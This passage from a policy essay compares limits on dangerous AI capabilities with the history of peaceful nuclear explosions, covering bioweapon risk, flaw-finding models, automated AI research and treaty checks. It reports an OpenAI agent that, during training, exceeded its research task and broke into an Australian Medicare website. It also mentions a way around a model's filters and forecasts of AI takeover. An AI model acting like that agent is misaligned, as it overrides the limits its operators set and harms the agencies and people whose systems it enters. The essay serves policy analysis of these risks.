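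AI companies, DNA suppliers and governments are the ones who can refuse. People who might die in an epidemic have no veto like the one Colorado's voters won, and they would not know which model to object to.

The loss depends on how much lawmakers try to stop. Help with making a weapon has almost no lawful market, so companies would lose almost nothing by giving it up. Stopping AI from working on viruses, toxins and proteins would cost a great deal. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's own search for treatments for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy and its work with six organizations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, whereas Plowshare never had customers like these.

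The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, with or without AI. But the ban depends partly on purpose, since it covers agents that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining. A government could call its work defensive, much as India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. The nuclear test ban leaves no room for that argument because it covers every nuclear explosion. An equivalent ban on AI would cover all its uses in studying dangerous germs, even for developing vaccines, and hardly anyone would accept that.

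So a complete halt is implausible, and narrowing is the realistic goal. How well narrowing works depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that found that cutting off information and materials might stop a lone attacker, but that a state program mostly has to be deterred. American intelligence agencies think several states probably have biological weapons programs, and those states could train or adapt their own models.

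Companies do most of the enforcement today, and they can change their rules when competition gets harder. Governments have stronger tools. In 2026 American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some American organizations only after the government approved. But one country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere.

A legal duty to screen DNA orders looks like the best candidate for a lasting restriction. Inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders, without judging what a scientist or a model intended. The duty would need to cover suppliers in most countries, or buyers would go to suppliers that didn't screen. It would not stop a state that makes its own DNA.

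## AI that finds and exploits software flaws

A company repairing its software and a criminal trying to break into it start by looking for the same mistakes in the code. Until somebody uses the result, the search doesn't show which of them is doing it. This makes flaw-finding AI the closest match to peaceful nuclear explosions, whose designers learned much the same things whether they were digging a canal or testing a warhead. Software is the harder case because even the product is the same. Biologists eventually produce either a vaccine or a weapon, but a list of flaws in a hospital's computers helps both the hospital and anyone who wants to attack it.

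Finding software flaws differs from peaceful nuclear explosions in one way that favors defenders. Once everyone has installed the repair for a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, whereas using nuclear explosives for canals or gas wells did not make warheads less dangerous. Defenders who find flaws first can therefore eliminate them, so they want the capability at least as much as attackers do.

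### How able the 2026 models are

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, reported in the spring of 2026 that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found 271 of the flaws fixed in a single release. That was about ten times as many as earlier work with AI had found. Mozilla said the model found no new kinds of flaw, so the gain was in speed and quantity.

Breaking into a whole network takes more than finding one flaw. In tests from the same period, a model often got stuck when a network was divided into separate zones, especially between office computers and the machines that run physical equipment, and then needed hints from human experts. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so those tests probably understate what is possible now. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could finish alone, measured by the time an expert would need,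 was doubling about every eight months.

In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, jointly warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so assumptions about risk can go out of date "in months, not years" (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) defends Australian networks and also breaks into foreign ones.

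The shorter time matters because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after they come out. If attackers need 60 days after the release to exploit a flaw, the hospital is safe, but if AI cuts that to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 25. In that case, an AI that helped the software's maker find the flaw has made the hospital worse off, unless the hospital also updates faster. The agencies advised organizations to update faster and to replace old systems that no longer receive repairs. They also called AI a vital tool for defense, Cyber Daily reported.

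### Limits that companies set for themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected organizations, mostly ones that make or protect widely used software. The later split between Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted customers applies to hacking as well as biology.

OpenAI began a similar arrangement, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals. Google's safety framework sets a level of hacking ability at which the company is supposed to add protections, and Google also runs its own agents that find software flaws. All three companies therefore restrict the public more than they restrict selected defenders or themselves.

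Anthropic went further on November 30, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It is separate from the company's six-week delay in training its next model, though some headlines conflated the two.

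The pause covers new models, so Anthropic kept selling Fable 5.2, a strong model it had released earlier that month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's trading can't show that the pause cost Anthropic nothing, but investors evidently did not expect it to cost much. They may change their minds if it lasts a year while competitors release better models.

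*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of cyberattacks depends on the safeguards developers build and how well they test them. Amodei also expects the same AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others misuse. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his point about defense doesn't depend on trusting him, because the flaws in Mozilla's software were fixed.

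### The American order of June 12

The United States is the only country whose government has halted a model of this kind, and the halt lasted less than three months. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic under export controls to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because that was the only way to be sure of complying.

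Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details, but that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's filters. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. Siddiqui's *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (2026) reports that it named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as an example.

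Anthropic had an incentive to play the matter down, but if its account is right, the order did very little to reduce the world's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It also cut off defenders, so an Australian hospital or a German software company could not have used the models to check its own code.

The argument resembles the one over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, when American officials disagreed about whether a single detectable atom abroad counted as a violation. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a general method of bypassing Fable's filters, and that it suspected no company could make a perfect filter. A rule against any bypass would keep every strong model off the market. A looser rule would require someone to decide how much hacking help is too much, and no government has published such a threshold.

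Two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing of AI for cyber and other risks. The government then imposed a block without a public test. The public models later became available again, and by September 12 Vonk (2026) was using Fable 5.1 to help write *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. So a government can block one company's model in an afternoon, but it is harder to keep the block in place when competitors sell similar models.

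### How long a limit lasts

Amodei writes that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Open-weight models are somewhat further behind, and the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025.

Given that gap and the doubling time of eight months, the best free model could finish hacking tasks roughly 50 to 70 percent as long as those the best closed model could finish. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap refers to general ability, so the true figure for hacking could be higher or lower. But the calculation suggests that a filter on a closed model holds back only the newest hacking abilities, and for less than a year.

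A head start of several months can still be useful. Firefox users are safer because Mozilla repaired the 271 flaws before a free model could find them. A head start doesn't protect equipment that nobody updates, which will still be open to attack when free models can find its flaws. Companies could reasonably drop their filters on abilities that free models already have, since those filters mainly inconvenience honest users.

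*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, objects on principle to restricting advanced AI to "the blessed few" and asks for narrow limits aimed at specific, measurable risks. The objection to selective release has some force in security, because much of the world's software depends on small companies and volunteers, who are less likely to be given access. But hacking is among the more measurable risks, so the post's own standard would seem to allow some limits on AI that can do it.

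### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. After trying and failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance program, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to the early morning of June 19 in Australia, which was still June 18 in America.

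| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw |
| November 10 | The government announces a regulator for AI safety |

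The government learned of the breach 84 days later, and only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The model was internal, so it had none of the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Filters, vetting and a pause on general release would not have prevented the breach, because they control what customers can do. The AEC likewise caused the leaks at Gnome and Sedan while testing technology it was developing.

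OpenAI apologized, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it promised stronger safeguards and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defenses. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures against rogue agents to a parliamentary committee in October.

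The Australian government commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the planned regulator, which could penalize companies that neglect security, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any existing Australian law, and that the reviewers suggested making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by one's AI model. A company could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps, so the proposal is less strict than Colorado's rule on nuclear explosions, under which taking care is no defense.

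Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has announced the withdrawal of any capability. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written for the prime minister's department, recommended that the government use more AI in its own defenses. It also recommended that Australia keep encouraging leading AI companies to set up research and training there, to gain more leverage over them. In October several government websites had gone offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, concluded that the government should use the technology "to find vulnerabilities before others do".

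The visible harm led to action, but it increased demand for the capability. Tritium in the gas from Rulison gave customers a reason to refuse the gas, and nobody proposed another explosion to fix the problem. By contrast, a country whose websites AI can break into has a good reason to want AI that checks them. One minor breach is a weak test, and an attack that shut down hospitals for weeks might produce a much harsher response, though the hospitals would still want better tools for finding flaws.

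### What a rule could forbid

The answers to the four questions drawn from the nuclear record explain why a halt is so unlikely. The harm is real, but victims may not notice it for months or know that an AI was involved. Only the AI companies and the governments that regulate them have an effective power to refuse. Australia can set conditions for companies that want to do business there, but it can't stop a foreign company that doesn't.

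Giving up AI that finds software flaws would be expensive for software makers, banks and governments, which have the influence to object. Those that obeyed a ban would stop using it to check their own code, while criminals and hostile states carried on. Violations would also be hard to detect, because a search for flaws looks from outside like any other work in a data center, whereas seismometers can pick up a nuclear explosion from another continent.

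The diplomats who tried to separate peaceful explosions from weapons tests came up with arrangements that have rough equivalents here.

| Nuclear arrangement | Closest equivalent for AI | Where the equivalent falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose | Ban all use of AI to look for flaws | Outsiders can't detect the search, and defenders need it |
| Have a nuclear power set off the device for its customer | Have the AI company run the model and give customers only the results | A harbor can't be used as a bomb, but a list of flaws can be used to break in |
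| Let other countries inspect the devices | Let outside testers examine a model before release | They can measure its skill, but the same skill serves repair and attack |

The United States wanted to keep peaceful explosions under a test ban in 1958, and the Soviet Union wanted the same in 1977. Both eventually dropped the demand, because by then few customers still needed the explosions and a ban on weapons tests was worth more to them. Neither condition holds for flaw-finding AI. Its defensive use is growing, and a government that gave up the technology could not check whether its rivals had done the same. Many governments also want to use it offensively, through agencies such as the Australian Signals Directorate.

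Developers can therefore plausibly do no more about the capability itself than delay its release and limit who gets it, and competition limits the delay to months. Governments can do more about how developers behave. They could require companies to keep models without safeguards off the open internet, report break-ins within days and let outsiders test a model before release. Defenders would lose almost nothing, since a model can search a company's code without being able to reach a government's website. These rules would also have covered the Medicare breach, which limits on customers did not. They would not cover someone running a downloaded model, so the main protection there is to repair flaws before downloadable models can find them.

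## AI that builds better AI

Companies that give defenders early access to a flaw-finding model are counting on a head start of a few months. That head start will shrink if new models arrive faster, and AI already does much of the work of developing them. In automated AI research, AI systems write training code, prepare data, choose and run experiments, and look for faults in the next model. When each generation of AI helps build its successor, researchers call it recursive self-improvement.

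Unlike a fake nude or a break-in, automated AI research doesn't harm anyone directly. Many researchers still consider it the most dangerous capability line, because it could bring all the others sooner and leave people less time to prepare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give two more reasons in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They doubt that companies will manage to give the intended goals to an AI that can replace their researchers, and an AI with the wrong goals would then be designing its successors. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and maybe the model itself. Lifland and his colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development.

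Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

### When help becomes a runaway process

AI can do a lot of research without causing explosive progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs 12 months to build one generation of AI, and that each generation lets it build the next in 80 percent of the time the last one took. The next three generations take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. However many the company builds, the total never passes 60 months, so in theory it could make unlimited progress in five years.

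If the easy improvements instead run out faster than AI gets better at finding new ones, and each generation takes 10 percent longer than the last, progress slows down even when AI does nearly all the work. Most of the disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to reality, and we can't tell which from the share of code that AI writes.

### Google's two answers

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has given evidence for both sides. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

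By September, AI was making 91.3 percent of the code changes inside DeepMind, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site. But only 11.9 percent of the requests to merge new code were fully autonomous, meaning a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. Both figures can be true because an engineer who sends an AI four messages and accepts its code has written none of it, yet the change doesn't count as autonomous.

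At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and said people would keep overseeing it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

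Both statements could be true, since AI could take over much of the work and speed up releases without yet raising the long-run rate of progress. Google also had reason to avoid finding a large speed-up in a safety report, where it would have raised awkward questions about releasing the model, and to sound ahead of its competitors in an interview about successful products.

### An outside look at Anthropic

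The best independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including data on unreleased models. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

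According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the data. The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores, and it falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

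METR has some credibility because the result surprised its own staff and because it had criticized Anthropic before. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check only the weaker part of METR's case, and much of that part concerns tasks with clear right answers.

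### Choosing the right experiment

Skeptics doubt that a speed-up like this can keep growing. Huxiu's essay argues that chips will limit it, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps nobody can speed up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If experiments on chips take half of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. The essay also predicts that improvements will get harder to find and that AI will struggle where no automatic test can show whether an idea is good.

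An AI could get around part of the chip limit by choosing better experiments, so that it needs fewer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill, which they call experimental research taste, in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

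Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding AI under the same limits. At least two attempted each problem, and the AI was compared with the best human attempt. If that expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a result that the AI reached in 20, the AI scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' score doubled about every 14 months before December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

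With only eight problems, the uncertainty is wide, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Leaving aside chip time, the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no speedup. So AI is quickly getting better at matching what a good human researcher can achieve in a week, but is improving much more slowly at surpassing it. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback, which favors AI.

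*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested an earlier step in research, deciding what to work on and how. It compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do, and the AI fell well short. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The AI could often find the general direction a field was taking but was worse at turning it into a concrete approach. This is a good test of whether AI thinks like a research community, though an AI would also score poorly if it had a better idea than the community did.

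Results on the two benchmarks suggest that AI can run a well-defined investigation at least as efficiently as an expert, but is not yet as good at deciding which investigations are worthwhile. If so, AI could speed up research substantially while people still choose the problems.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project now expects this to change soon. Its members predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, all the contributors to its update thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the member who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would happen before 2029. The November contributors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

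METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. The group's methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them start from what is happening at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's earlier model had given the current speed-up less than a 4 percent chance, even on its most aggressive settings. Either METR's figure is too high or the model was badly wrong, and the group has mostly assumed that the model was wrong.

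Lifland and Kokotajlo's group has changed its forecasts a good deal in one year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's scenario. By November the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The forecasts are a reasonable warning that automated research could arrive within a government's planning horizon, but they don't give a dependable date.

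### The money is on the other side

The gas companies left Plowshare because each well lost money. Investors in AI are seeing much better results. In November 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Plowshare cost the American government roughly $1.6 billion in total in today's money, about as much as Nvidia now takes in every 30 hours.

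The companies that buy the chips are growing quickly too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

This money comes from selling AI, and a company could in principle keep selling its current models without using them to develop new ones. But customers pay for the same coding agents that write the developer's own training code. A developer could hardly remove that capability without giving up its product, so a rule would have to restrict the company's own use of the product to develop new models.

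A company that automates its AI research also benefits directly, through better models and lower costs. Nuclear gas extraction lost out to hydraulic fracturing, which was cheaper, whereas AI is cheaper than the human experts it competes with, who cost 30 times as much in Jaffe and Sherburn's test. Automating AI research could still become uneconomic if revenue stopped covering the cost of ever larger training runs, but current figures don't support predicting that.

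### Looking for the unsellable gas

Instruments could detect tritium in the gas from Rulison, but an AI model that other AI systems helped design carries no comparable trace. A bank choosing between two models can't tell which experiments AI systems planned, and would probably take the better model anyway.

Liability law could make some companies more careful. From December 9, 2026, a revised European directive on defective products is due to cover software, including AI, and an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was negligent. This resembles the rule that Colorado's voters imposed on nuclear explosions, but Colorado also required the money for damages to be available beforehand. Liability works poorly against the largest harms because a company can't lose more than it has, so damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it add no deterrence.

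Insurers could refuse to cover such risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Reactor builders met the same problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. Congress solved it in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and promised government money beyond what insurers would pay. A government that wanted AI as much as Congress wanted reactors could do the same for AI developers.

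Customers might refuse a company's AI agents too, especially after an accident worse than the Medicare breach. But a developer can use automated researchers internally without selling them to anybody, whereas the gas wells' output was worthless until households agreed to burn it. Customers could put pressure on automated research only by taking away the revenue that pays for it.

### Superintelligence and the public

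In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

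The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe, or none ever, while 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. A Gallup survey the same year found that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll deserves some caution, but Gallup's result points the same way.

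Public opinion of this kind hasn't stopped anything yet. Survey respondents can oppose superintelligence without giving anything up, and most voters care more about other subjects. The people who signed the statement also don't control anything the developers need, unlike the Pennsylvanians who stopped Project Ketch, which needed a lease on state land.

People who live near proposed data centers are in a better position, because these projects need land, zoning permits, water and a lot of electricity, and local officials can refuse some of these. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed American projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, though only $18 billion of that was blocked outright. It counted another $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects over the next three months. The energy news organization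 Heatmap found that at least 25 projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024.

Local opposition to data centers is the closest match to a community refusing a nuclear explosion, but the objections are different. Residents complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and lost farmland, and they would object just as much to a data center that was never used to train a new model. A company can also answer such complaints with quieter cooling, its own power plant or a payment to the town.

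A project refused in one place can also continue elsewhere or under another authority. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a huge data center called Project Blue. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project on the same land under the county's rules. Similarly, when the AEC gave up on Alaska, it fired its crater shot in Nevada, and Plowshare continued.

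Local refusals could matter more if they spread to whole states or the country. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers. It would limit AI research indirectly, by limiting the chips available, and would restrict both medical and weapons-related work. Developers would keep their existing data centers.

### What companies have given up

Anthropic has made the most definite promises of any large developer, but in February 2026 it withdrew the most important one, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were inadequate. The new policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone.

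Anthropic's policy still contains thresholds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the one for "dramatic acceleration" of research. But Anthropic can revise its own thresholds, so an outsider's view that it has crossed one doesn't oblige it to stop.

In November, Anthropic slowed down a little. Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller experiments. It would also wait 14 days before using each new top model for research on making AI more capable. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that OpenAI supported the call for a slower pace without committing to anything concrete.

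The AI Futures Project estimated in a December post reacting to the announcement that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay. The effect is probably small mainly because other developers keep going and Anthropic's own researchers keep experimenting, so most of the work that would have happened in those six weeks still happens.

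The 14-day wait also slows research less than it seems to, because the company keeps using its previous model. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, waiting two weeks to use it delays progress by about a day and a half. Huxiu reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every developer, which by the same arithmetic would delay progress by six to nine days per model. These waits might be more useful as time for testing, because a developer could find dangerous behavior in a new model before using it to help design the next one.

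cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) summarizes some critics' suspicion that large companies want a slowdown because strict rules would protect companies rich enough to comply and shut out smaller competitors. That could explain why a company supports regulation, but it doesn't explain well why one would delay its own model while competitors continue.

### What a treaty could check

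Companies say they can't stop alone, so several groups have proposed that governments stop them together. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban large training runs and require monitoring of every cluster bigger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips.

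These proposals concentrate on computing power because inspectors can find it.

| What a treaty could limit | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Count them at the few factories that make them | Chips sold before the treaty, or smuggled |
| Large data centers | Satellite images and electricity records | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers |
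| Large training runs | Require developers to declare them and save snapshots of the model for checking | Work split into pieces below the limit |
| AI doing AI research | Put outside staff inside the companies | Small experiments, and whatever a company withholds |

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much electricity as 58,000 American homes use. Power use on that scale is hard to hide, but sixteen chips need only about as much as nine homes. Jaffe and Sherburn's AI researchers used one chip each, so a treaty that caught every large training run would still miss many useful experiments.

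A fixed limit on chips would also become less effective over time. If an AI gets 2.3 times as much out of an hour of chip time as a human expert does, a small permitted cluster becomes as useful as a much larger one was before. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and governments would have to agree each time.

Outside staff could see more. METR's work at Anthropic shows this is practical, and cnBeta reports that OpenAI has said it would support similar checks. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report to keep it from other developers, and Chinese inspectors would be far less welcome than METR. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same difficulty over inspecting each other's peaceful explosives.

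### The United States and China

An agreement would need both the United States and China, which have made little progress toward one. Their officials first met formally to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have no treaty limiting AI development.

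If the Chinese government came to believe that American AI would soon let the United States overwhelm any opponent, it might attack first to prevent that. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such an advantage may not be technically possible, but a government could start a war over a threat it mistakenly believed in. Chinese military researchers already treated DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, although a private company had achieved it.

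Patell and Guest propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This is a narrower kind of restraint than abandoning peaceful nuclear explosions, because the country would still build the AI and would promise only not to use it in one way. They compare their proposal with American decisions in the Cold War to shape nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

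The promise would be hard to believe, because a government that planned to break it would make the same promise and wait until it was strong enough. Even an honest government could change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or lose an election to someone who would break the promise. Penalties that matter today, such as a damaged reputation, might look trivial to a country that no longer needed allies. Patell and Guest also consider steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, though some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist. They are more hopeful if the other side is unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, since a modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

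A ban on large training runs would avoid part of this problem, because China could check compliance by counting chips and buildings, without trusting American intentions. The test ban treaty took the same approach to nuclear explosions. But the leading country would have to give up its lead, and each side would want to know that the other had no hidden data centers before it shut down its own data centers.

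### Whether to halt it

The best argument for a halt now is that governments may be unable to enforce one later. Today only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need chips and buildings that outsiders can find. If automated research makes strong AI cheap, that will no longer be true, and a government that waits for proof of danger may have nothing left to inspect. A mistaken pause would delay progress by some years, which people could make up later, whereas a takeover by AI would be permanent.

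The argument depends on the pause holding. A halt in one country would mostly give another the lead, and the small effect of Anthropic's delay suggests that a single company's halt would achieve little. Even a joint halt could go wrong if chips and methods kept improving during it, because whoever ended it first could make a very large jump. Some losses would also be permanent, since a delayed drug can't help patients who die before it arrives.

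The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers can learn to align powerful AI without building it, and about how soon automated research will take off. A pause gives researchers much less useful time if they need to study the stronger models. Someone who expects automated research to take off in 2027 will accept a crude and expensive halt that would seem absurd to someone who trusts Google's October figures.

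A halt to automated AI research is very unlikely, because it would bar companies from using their own AI on their own code, and few outsiders could tell whether they had complied. A limit on the largest training runs is more practical. It would restrict some harmless projects and miss many small experiments, but it would slow the step that turns better research into a more powerful model.

Governments could start on the checks a halt would need before they agree on whether to have one. They could require developers to declare large training runs, report how much of their research AI is doing, and admit inspectors with access like METR's. The inspectors would show the government the full evidence, including what Anthropic kept from the public.
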